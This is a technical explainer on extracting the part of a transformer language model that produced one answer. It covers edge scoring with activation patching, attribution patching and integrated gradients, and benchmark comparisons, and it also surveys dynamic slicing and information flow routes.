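# Extracting the part of a neural network that produced one answer

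## Explaining one answer by a part of the network

Circuit extraction for a single input is a group of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher takes one prompt and a language model's answer to it, and looks for a small part of the network that accounts for that answer. The result is a graph of some of the model's components, with an arrow wherever the output of one feeds into another. The researcher treats everything outside the graph as unimportant for this answer, though it may be essential for another.

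Such methods only make sense if most of a network contributes little to any one answer. There is decent evidence that this is at least roughly true of language models. It is less settled whether the extracted part shows how the model arrived at its answer or just produces the same output in a different way.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all of this work deals with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The model then keeps one vector per token position, and each layer adds to it in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

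Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head carries information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the head as taking in the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, weighting them, and adding the result to the current token's stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and shrinks the result back to the original size before adding it to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one number, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

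What makes the graph possible is that components only ever add. A component can cancel an earlier contribution, but only by adding its negative. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the total that the heads of layer $k$ added, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the MLP of that layer added. So the input to a component in layer 9 is the embedding plus the output of every component in the earlier layers, and each of those outputs is a separate term. The component's own output does not split up so neatly, because the attention weights and the MLP's nonlinear function mix the terms together. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component uses it, complicates the sum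 a little. On a fixed input the rescaling comes down to roughly one number per position, and Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights.)

The nodes of the computational graph are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ if the output of $i$ is one of the terms in the input of $j$. Edges can skip layers because each term stays in the sum until the end. For example, a head in layer 1 has an edge to the MLP of layer 10 and another to the logits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorised view of a transformer, in which every node connects to all the earlier ones.

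The number of edges grows quickly with the number of layers and heads. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. That makes 158 nodes, including the embedding and the logits, and *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges between them. The figure is so high partly because a head computes its query, key and value vectors separately from the stream, and each of the three has its own set of incoming edges. A head in the last layer has 144 earlier outputs to draw on for each vector, so it has 432 incoming edges. By the same count, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 386,713 edges, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 1,592,881. GPT-2 XL has even more, 2,235,025, despite having only 1.5 billion parameters, because the count depends on the number of layers and heads and not on how wide they are.

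### Keeping a subgraph and ablating the rest

In this literature, a query is a single prompt together with the output to be explained. (It is unrelated to the query vectors inside attention heads.) For example, a shortened version of one of Wu and Barez's prompts is "When Amy and Laura got a snack, Laura gave it to", which a competent model continues with "Amy". The explanation would be a subgraph, a subset of the 32,491 edges that still favours "Amy" when the other edges carry no useful information.

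An experimenter cannot simply delete those other edges. Every component takes a sum as its input, and something has to stand in the place of each missing term. Replacing a value in this way is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement:

- **Zero.** This is the simplest option, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and it can push the model into a state that no real text produces.
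- **The mean.** The experimenter averages the component's output over many prompts and uses the average.
- **A value from a corrupted query.** The experimenter writes a second prompt that lacks the decisive cue, runs the model on it, and uses the values from that run.

Wu and Barez corrupt the snack sentence by replacing the repeated name with a third one: "When Amy and Laura got a snack, Nicholas gave it to". Now neither Amy nor Laura occurs twice, and nothing in the sentence favours one over the other.

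Running the subgraph then takes two passes. The experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted query and stores the output $o'_i$ of every node. Then the model runs on the original query, but each node $j$ receives a mixed input:

$$x_j = \sum_{(i \to j)\ \text{kept}} o_i \; + \sum_{(i \to j)\ \text{cut}} o'_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of node $i$ in the current run. The node receives values from the current run along the kept edges and stored values along the cut edges. As Miller and colleagues point out, information from the original query can therefore reach the logits only through the kept edges. Experimenters work with edges because ablating a whole node changes the input of everything downstream of it, whereas cutting an edge changes the input of only one component.

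The choice of corrupted query determines what the subgraph can explain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads, corrupted by replacing her with Joe Biden. Swapping values between runs on these two prompts will find components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It will miss components that make the answer a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, the subgraph for the snack sentence can explain why the model output "Amy" rather than "Laura", but not why it output a name.

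The effect is larger with multiple-choice questions. Wu and Barez keep the answer options and replace the question with a bare request for the most likely option, so that the edges they find capture the interaction between question and options. The MIB benchmark, a standard test for circuit-finding methods, instead relabels the options from letters to numbers. According to Wu and Barez, the edges found this way are mostly involved in matching labels. The same model answering the same question can therefore be given two different explanations, and neither is wrong for the contrast used to produce it.

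### Which question the subgraph answers

It helps to keep apart three things that one might want to know about the snack sentence.

One question is which words mattered. Input attribution methods, such as saliency maps, estimate how sensitive the output is to each token, and here they would presumably pick out the names. Barez and colleagues note that such methods show which parts of the input influenced a prediction, but not how the model processed them. Two models could depend on the same two words and process them quite differently.

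Another question is how the model handles sentences of this type in general. Researchers call the task indirect object identification, and it has become the standard test case. To study it, they assemble a dataset of similar sentences, measure how cutting each edge changes the output, and average the effect over the dataset. Wu and Barez call the resulting subgraph a capability circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and keeps the components that recur in at least a set share of them. Both kinds of circuit describe a skill and are judged by their performance on the whole dataset.

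The remaining question is which components and connections mattered for this one sentence. Extraction for a single input addresses only this question. The answer to it is a subgraph of the model's own components, which Wu and Barez call a query circuit.

The difference between a query circuit and a capability circuit matters more when similar prompts are hard to produce. One can make a thousand versions of the snack sentence by swapping names. This is much harder for one of the medical exam questions that Wu and Barez use, in which a man with sarcoidosis has leg pain that gets worse when he puts weight on his legs. Nobody has a dataset of prompts that all make the model do whatever it does with that question, and it is unclear what would belong in one. A doctor who wants to know why the model chose its answer therefore can't get an account of a general skill, and such an account might not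 help anyway.

Averaging also gives little weight to an edge that is decisive for only one prompt in fifty, so a capability circuit will probably omit it. A query circuit can include that edge, but it can also include edges whose estimated importance on the one prompt is mostly noise, because no averaging reduces the noise. Wu and Barez think this is a main reason why methods designed for capability circuits do worse on single queries.

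### Components, neurons and learned features

The nodes don't have to be heads and MLPs. These are convenient because the model is already divided into them, but they are coarse. One MLP does many unrelated jobs across different texts, so a reader who learns that the MLP in layer 9 contributed to "Amy" knows where something happened but very little about what the MLP did.

The obvious refinement is to use single neurons, but these are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

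Learned features are an attempt to get around the problem. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that a person can name, such as "inside an acronym". A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes when active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which imitate one MLP each, from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

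Transcoders have a practical advantage over sparse autoencoders for building graphs. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, which leaves the nonlinear MLP between one such state and the next. Transcoder features replace the MLP, so an effect can be traced from feature to feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and traced graphs through this replacement model. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so the nodes of the graph are no longer parts of the original network.

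Work in 2026 reopened the question of whether learned features are needed at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons wrongly measured neurons at the MLP's output, where the model has already mixed them together. Using the values inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better scoring method, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task, making the circuit about as compact as one built from autoencoder features. These circuits were selected for a simple grammatical task using 300 pairs of sentences per template, so applying the result to single difficult prompts is an extrapolation.

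*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 publicly available transcoders and finds that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, such features typically make up around half of all feature activity, and sometimes well over half. Neurons are also about as readable as transcoder features when judged only by the texts that activate them most strongly, but they become noticeably harder to interpret over the full range of activation. Transcoders are clearly better at representing very specific concepts. For a set of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to its phrase about three times in four, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. It seems that neurons were dismissed too early, but that learned features are still worth using when an explanation depends on fine distinctions.

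### Small enough to read, large enough to account for the output

Whatever the nodes are, a useful subgraph must be simple enough for a person to read and still account for the model's output. These requirements conflict, though each is easy to meet alone. The complete network reproduces its own output perfectly without explaining anything, and a graph with three edges is easy to read but will almost never produce the answer.

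Wu and Barez's results show roughly how much of a model's performance a small subgraph can recover. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, a subgraph with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, recovered on average about 60% of the model's performance on the question. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of ten candidate subgraphs for each question. On astronomy questions with the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges recovered about 40%. Although 5,000 edges is a tiny fraction of either model, it is far more than anyone can take in by looking.

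Graphs of features have the same problem. Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that their pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they had to build an interactive viewer to explore it. To produce the paper's diagrams, which have a dozen or so labelled boxes, a researcher simplifies the graph further, using judgement to group similar features.

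## Scoring each connection for one input

To reduce GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges to a few hundred or a few thousand, a researcher needs a way to rank them. Nearly every method starts by giving each edge a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output on the query. The most direct way to get this score is to change the edge and see how the output changes. This is slow, and most of the other methods are attempts to get a similar score faster.

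### Replacing one edge at a time

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted query, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures how much the output changes. Measuring the change requires a metric $L$ that turns the output into a single number. For the snack sentence, the usual choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Amy" minus the logit of "Laura". For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez use the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the incorrect ones.

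Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the original sentence and 2.2 after the experimenter has patched one edge. The score of that edge is 0.8. In general,

$$a_e = L\big(M(q)\big) - L\big(M(q \mid \text{do}(e \leftarrow e'))\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $q$ is the query, $e$ is the value on the edge in the original run and $e'$ is its value in the corrupted run. The "do" means that the experimenter overwrites the first with the second. A positive score means that the edge supported the answer, and a negative score means that it worked against it. (Wu and Barez subtract in the opposite order, which flips the signs.)

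This quantity is called the edge's indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis. Changing "Laura" to "Nicholas" affects the output by many routes, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through this edge. All downstream components recompute after the replacement, so the score includes effects several layers later.

Patching also works in the other direction, starting from the corrupted run and restoring a single edge's original value. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the first direction (noising) as a measure of necessity and the second (denoising) as a measure of sufficiency. The two measures can differ completely for the same edge, as an example below shows.

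Activation patching is slow because it requires a separate run of the model for every edge. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses direct edge ablation as an independent check on faster methods, but only on GPT-2, because one run per edge is impractical for models with around a million edges. Even at twenty runs a second, scoring all 1,592,881 edges of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one query would take about 22 hours.

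ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first widely used automatic method of this type. It goes through the graph and removes an edge if the metric then stays within a set tolerance of the full model's value. In Wu and Barez's test on a single snack-type sentence in GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours on an A100 graphics processor, while the gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

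### A gradient in place of the rerun

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating their results. Neel Nanda proposed it for nodes, and Syed, Rager and Conmy extended it to edges in 2023 as edge attribution patching (EAP).

Treat $L$ as a function of the value on one edge, with everything else about the query fixed. A first-order Taylor approximation around the original value gives

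$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

where $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the value on the edge changes. Rearranging this gives an estimate of the indirect effect:

$$a_e = L(e) - L(e') \approx (e - e')^\top \nabla_e L$$

This looks as if it still needs a separate gradient for every edge, but it doesn't. The edge from node $i$ to node $j$ carries the output $o_i$, which is one term in the sum $x_j$ that node $j$ receives. Nudging any term of a sum changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into $j$ share one gradient, the gradient with respect to $x_j$. The estimate becomes

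$$a_{i \to j} \approx (o_i - o'_i)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

A forward pass on each of the two queries gives all the outputs $o_i$ and $o'_i$. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the gradients $\partial L / \partial x_j$. An attention head has three gradients, one for each of its separate inputs. Each edge then needs only one dot product, which takes very little compute, so three passes are enough however many edges there are.

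The estimate is accurate only if the metric changes roughly linearly as the edge goes from its original value to its corrupted one, and often it doesn't.

### Saturation, and averaging along a line

Suppose an edge carries a signal of strength $x$, where $x = 4$ on the original query and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. A later component caps the signal at 1 and passes it on to the logit difference, so $L(x) = \min(x, 1)$.

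Activation patching gives the true effect, $L(4) - L(0) = 1$. The plain gradient gives a score of $(4 - 0) \times 0 = 0$, because the function is already flat at $x = 4$. EAP would therefore rank this edge with edges that do nothing, even though the whole logit difference depends on it.

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over the whole line between the two values. From 0 to 1 the slope is 1, and from 1 to 4 it is 0. The average is therefore 0.25, which gives the correct score of $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. In practice, one can evaluate the slope at only a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points (0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4), only the first has a slope of 1, so the score is 0.8. With fifty points it is 0.96.

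Real transformers have many functions like this. For example, an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to a small change in its input, although a large change could shift that weight entirely to other tokens.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined integrated gradients with EAP in 2024, and the result, EAP-IG, became the standard method. In Wu and Barez's notation, with $z$ and $z'$ for the token embeddings of the original and corrupted queries, the score is

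$$a_e \approx (e - e')^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\Big(M\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)\Big)$$

The model runs on $m$ blends of the two queries, and the score uses the average gradient. With $m = 1$ the only "blend" is the original query itself, and the formula reduces to EAP. (The implementations don't always match this. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neurons, point out that one-step EAP-IG in the MIB benchmark's code is not the same as EAP, which takes its gradient at the original input.)

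This formula blends the embeddings rather than the value on the edge. That makes no difference in the example above, but in a deep network the value on an edge in layer 9 may not move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so the score may not match activation patching. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also tests a variant that interpolates the activations themselves. This variant has to repeat the procedure for each layer, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

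A newer variant, EAP-GP, follows a path that depends on the gradients instead of a straight line, to avoid flat regions. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that includes both methods, EAP-GP needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. It has not clearly produced better results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the two on indirect object identification in a standard and an adversarially trained model. The area under the faithfulness curve, which summarises how well subgraphs of increasing size reproduce the output, was 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG but negative in both models for EAP-GP.

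### Relevance in place of gradients

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes what it computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique, originally for explaining image classifiers. It starts with the output and distributes it backwards over the components of each layer, using rules that aim to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put the resulting coefficients into the attribution patching formula in place of the gradient:

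$$a_n \approx (n - n')^\top \rho_n$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are a component's original and corrupted activations, and $\rho_n$ is its propagation coefficient. (I have kept the sign convention used above.)

Most of the rules for transformers treat part of a nonlinear function as a constant during the backward pass. For an attention head, they hold the attention weights constant, so the head becomes a weighted sum. For layer normalisation, they hold constant the number that the layer divides by. The GELU function inside many MLPs multiplies its input $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$, and the rule holds that factor constant.

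The same treatment works on the capped component. At $x = 4$ its output is 1, which is $x$ times 0.25. Freezing the 0.25 gives a score of $(4 - 0) \times 0.25 = 1$, which is correct and requires no averaging. But the frozen factor is the slope of the line from zero to the current value, so the score can be wrong when the corrupted value isn't zero. If the corrupted value were 2, the true effect would be 0, since 2 and 4 are both above the cap. Integrated gradients would correctly give 0, but the relevance score would be $(4 - 2) \times 0.25 = 0.5$.

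Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models. The difference was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were also large in the residual stream, where large activations and layer normalisation make the linear approximation poor, but they were smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation. Its main drawback is that someone has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

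These experiments scored nodes. Arora and colleagues substituted RelP for the gradients in MIB's edge-scoring methods and report that it works well there too.

### What the benchmarks favour

MIB compares scoring methods on four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, using two measures. CPR rewards subgraphs for favouring the correct answer, even if they do so more strongly than the full model, while CMD penalises any difference from the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures.

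Surprisingly, EAP-IG often beat activation patching, the method it approximates. Exact edge patching was excellent on indirect object identification in GPT-2, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. Exact patching scored 0.28 on this model, while random edge scores got 0.44, on a scale where 1 means that every true edge ranks above every false one. One possible reason for these poor results is that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Another is that it tests each edge separately, which is a problem for any method of this type.

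Later entries improved on EAP-IG mainly by combining or filtering scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging three gradient methods and a learned mask raised CPR on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team got strong CMD results by discarding edges with unstable scores.

In September 2026, a learned mask took first place on the leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a trainable score. At each training step, the program picks a budget $k$ at random and turns the scores into a mask that keeps roughly the top $k$ components and blends the others towards their corrupted values. It then adjusts the scores so that the output still favours the original answer. After a single training step, the scores are on average a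 form of integrated gradients, so the method can be seen as a continuation of EAP-IG.

A method whose subgraphs matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so the score of 5.6 means that many of the subgraphs favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute most of the lead to this overshoot. They summed $1 - \text{CMD}$ over twelve combinations of model and task. Their own method scored 9.1 out of a possible 12, and Matryoshka's released circuits scored 1.0.

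For a single query, EAP-IG is still the usual choice. *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default, and Wu and Barez build on it. The Matryoshka scores come from training on a whole dataset, and the paper leaves scores for individual examples to future work. EAP-IG doesn't always beat plain EAP, which did slightly better when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in three models on five tasks.

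### Noise in the scores from one input

All these benchmark results use scores averaged over many inputs. Wu and Barez tried the same method on single sentences, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where scores can be averaged or computed for one sentence. With 1,000 edges, a circuit based on averaged scores recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the dataset, while circuits based on single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. The comparison probably favors the averaged circuit a little, since errors on individual sentences can cancel out across the dataset.

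Gradient noise is part of the explanation. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change at one point, and in a deep network it can be quite different a short distance away. An edge that carries nothing relevant can therefore have a large gradient, and so a large score, by chance. Averaging over 1,000 sentences mostly cancels these errors but preserves the score of an edge that helps every time. If the errors were independent, they would shrink by a factor of about 32.

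The shared-task team that discarded unstable edges noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some inputs and negative on others from the same task. They resampled the training data many times and kept the edges whose sign stayed the same. This filter can't be used for a single query, and a single score doesn't show whether an unusual sign is noise or a real peculiarity of that input.

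Computing the score more precisely doesn't solve the problem. On astronomy questions, Wu and Barez increased the number of integration steps from 20 to as many as 1,000, with no improvement. They also tried averaging the scores over the question and nine paraphrases, but this did no better than using the question alone. If random noise were the only cause, averaging should have helped at least somewhat. They suggest that averaging also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

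### Edges that work together

The other difficulty is that an edge score describes the effect of removing one edge while the others stay in place, but extracting a subgraph means removing thousands of edges at once. This would be a problem even if every score were exact.

Suppose two edges have values $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 on the original query and 0 on the corrupted one. The output could be their AND, $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 only if both values are 1, or their OR, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, which is 1 if at least one is.

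| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the original query | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing one edge | 0 | 1 |
| Score of edge 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of edge 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 2 | 0 |
| True effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

For the AND, the scores add up to twice the true effect. The OR is worse because both edges score 0, which would put them at the bottom of a ranking even though removing both destroys the output. Patching in the other direction, by restoring one edge in the corrupted run, reverses the pattern. This has no effect for the AND but fully restores the output for the OR, so the AND edges score 0 and the OR edges score 1.

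The plain gradient gives the same scores as the table. Integrated gradients give each edge 0.5 for both the AND and the OR. Along the line from 0 to 1, both edges carry the same value $\alpha$. The slope with respect to one edge is $\alpha$ for the AND and $1 - \alpha$ for the OR, and both average to one half. The scores now add up to the true effect of removing both edges, and the OR edges are no longer at the bottom of the ranking. This may be partly why EAP-IG can beat exact patching on MIB. However, the AND and the OR now get the same scores, so you can no longer tell from the scores whether removing one edge would break the answer.

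ACDC handles the OR differently because it removes edges one at a time. It removes the first edge, since nothing changes, but then has to keep the second. The resulting subgraph works but shows only one of the two routes. This could help explain a result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). In the study's four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. So ACDC, the older method, may still find better small circuits when there is enough compute to run it.

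GPT-2 does something close to an OR when it processes sentences like the snack example. Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when an experimenter disables them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the name movers had an effect of only 0.14 when patched alone, against 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their original values to keep them from compensating, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

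These figures are already averages over many prompts, so averaging does not remove the problem, though it can reduce it when the redundancy is occasional. Suppose the second edge of the OR carries its signal in six sentences out of ten. The first edge then scores 0 in those six and 1 in the other four, and its average of 0.4 is high enough for it to be noticed. Someone who tests only one of those six sentences gets a score of 0 for the first edge.

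Testing combinations of edges directly is impractical because GPT-2 Small alone has about 528 million pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program to find sets of attention heads that have a large effect when patched together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1 8B, this took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. But with one configuration per model, the method's average faithfulness score over fifteen combinations of model and task was 0.59, the same as for exact scores of single heads.

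## Tracing importance back from the output

Each score in the previous section estimates an edge's effect on the model's final output. Other methods begin with a simpler, local score for how much one node contributed to the next. Local scores take little compute because a node's input is a sum, and one recorded run of the model is enough to compare the terms. But local scores alone don't rank nodes far from the output. If a head in layer 2 supplied a third of the input to an MLP in layer 5, the head's importance for the answer depends on how much the MLP mattered, which depends on the nodes after it.

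These methods therefore start at the output and work backwards. Some select which connections to keep at every step and continue only from those. Others add up all the routes from a node to the output before discarding anything, for example with personalised PageRank.

### Slicing a network like a program

The backward search has a precedent in software debugging. When a program prints a wrong number, most of its statements probably did not affect it. Mark Weiser introduced program slicing in 1981 to find the ones that might have. A programmer chooses a variable and a point in the program, together called the slicing criterion, and the method returns every statement that could affect the variable's value at that point on some input. Korel and Laski later introduced dynamic slicing, which returns only the statements that affected the value in one run.

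Zhang, Li and colleagues applied program slicing to image classifiers in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using a tool called NNSlicer. A statement in an ordinary program either affects the result being traced or doesn't, but almost every neuron in a network affects every output a little, so a slice needs a measure of each neuron's contribution and a threshold for deciding which neurons to keep.

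NNSlicer first runs the whole training set through the network and stores the average activation of each neuron. Then it runs the image of interest and subtracts these averages from the resulting activations. A neuron that is about equally active on every image ends up near zero, however large its activation is. The average serves the same purpose as the replacement value in an ablation.

The backward pass starts from the output neurons in the criterion. For a neuron $n$ that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the local contribution of input $i$ is

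$$c_i = C_n \times \Delta y_n \times w_i \, \Delta x_i$$

where $C_n$ is the contribution that $n$ itself has received so far, $w_i$ is the weight on the connection, and $\Delta y_n$ and $\Delta x_i$ are the activations of $n$ and of the input neuron after subtracting their averages. Suppose that $C_n = 1$ and $\Delta y_n = 2$, and that three inputs supply this 2 as $3 - 1.2 + 0.2$. Their local contributions are 6, −2.4 and 0.4. The second is negative because that input pulled $n$ down while $n$ was above its average.

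NNSlicer then discards the smallest contributions, as long as the discarded terms together make up less than a fraction $\theta$ of the neuron's activation. If the activation of $n$ is 4 and $\theta$ is 0.1, the input that contributed 0.2 can be discarded, because $0.2/4 = 0.05$. Also discarding the next input, which contributed $-1.2$, would give $|0.2 - 1.2|/4 = 0.25$, which is above $\theta$. The search continues from the two remaining inputs.

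However, NNSlicer passes on only the sign of each contribution, so the inputs with contributions of 6 and −2.4 add +1 and −1 to their neurons' totals. Zhang and colleagues do this because different operations produce contributions on different scales. A neuron's total is therefore the number of kept connections on which it helped minus the number on which it hurt. A neuron that helped on one connection and hurt on another has a total of zero and drops out of the slice, even if it helped a lot and hurt only slightly.

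The method is slow when it processes one image at a time. It took about 39 seconds on ResNet10, a network with 300,000 parameters, and more than nine minutes on ResNet18, which has 11 million. Processing images in batches reduced these times to 3.4 and 45 seconds per image.

Zhang and colleagues tested the slices with a method similar to ablation. They chose groups of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and computed a slice for each group. After they deleted the 55% of weights with the smallest contributions, the network still classified images from the chosen classes with about 80% accuracy, without retraining. Accuracy on the other classes fell much further, so the slices were specific to the chosen ones. Each slice summed contributions over many images, so the experiment is closer to a test of a capability circuit than of a circuit for a single answer.

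They also tested slices for single images. They trained a decision tree to predict an image's class from its slice alone, and flagged the image if the tree's prediction differed from the network's. This caught every successful attack from 17 methods for fooling classifiers with slightly altered images, although about one flagged image in six was normal. The slice of an altered image therefore differs systematically from the slices of normal images in the class that the network predicted, but this doesn't show that the neurons in the slice caused the mistake.

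### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies a similar search to language models. The nodes of its graph are the states of the residual stream at each token position, before and after each MLP, and the edges are the operations between those states. An attention head is an edge from one position to another, and an MLP is an edge from a state to the next state at the same position. The residual connection is also an edge, which copies the old state into the new one.

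The search starts at the final state above the last token. It keeps the edges into that state whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, then repeats this from the states those edges come from until it reaches the embeddings.

The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector is to the sum that it helped to form. If the state is $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

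where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, let $y = (4, 2)$ be the sum of $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The length of $y$ is 6. The first vector is at a distance of 2 from $y$ and the second at a distance of 4, so their proximities are 4 and 2 and their importances are two thirds and one third. A vector that points the opposite way from $y$ is further from $y$ than the origin is, so its importance is zero.

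To apply this to attention, Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. Each head's output then splits into one term for each token the head reads from, and each term gets its own importance. An MLP's output doesn't split this way, so each MLP counts as a single large piece, which is partly why MLPs tend to score higher than heads. One could use a different threshold for MLPs, but Ferrando and Voita did not try this.

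The method's main advantage is speed, because it needs only one forward pass and no replacement values. On a batch of 50 indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 Small, it took 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. It also works on any text, because it doesn't need a corrupted version.

The routes contained most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. They also contained several heads that patching had not found, some of which appeared on nearly every sentence. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on sentences with three different names, these generic heads disappeared. So did the heads that attend to the previous token, which researchers working manually had included in the circuit. They are important for both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to identifying the indirect object.

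Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of contrast. In one of their examples, the model reads that something lasted from, say, 1732 to 17__, and has to continue with a number above 32. For contrast, the original study of this task used prompts in which the first year ended in 01. The routes for these prompts were almost the same as for the ordinary ones, presumably because the model still has to find a number above 01. When the year ended in 00 instead, the heads that do the comparison became less important. This is a fair criticism of the original contrast, but a researcher who wants to separate the generic heads from the rest needs a second prompt for information flow routes too, and has to choose it in the same way.

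### What a cut-off at every step gets wrong

Both methods compare an edge only with the other edges into the same node. A node must matter enough to the output for the search to reach it, but after that neither method considers how much it mattered.

With $\tau = 0.04$, the search keeps a chain of five edges that each have an importance of 0.05, even though their product is only about one part in three million of the output. It discards an edge that directly supplies 3.9% of the output, along with everything behind that edge that it doesn't reach by another route.

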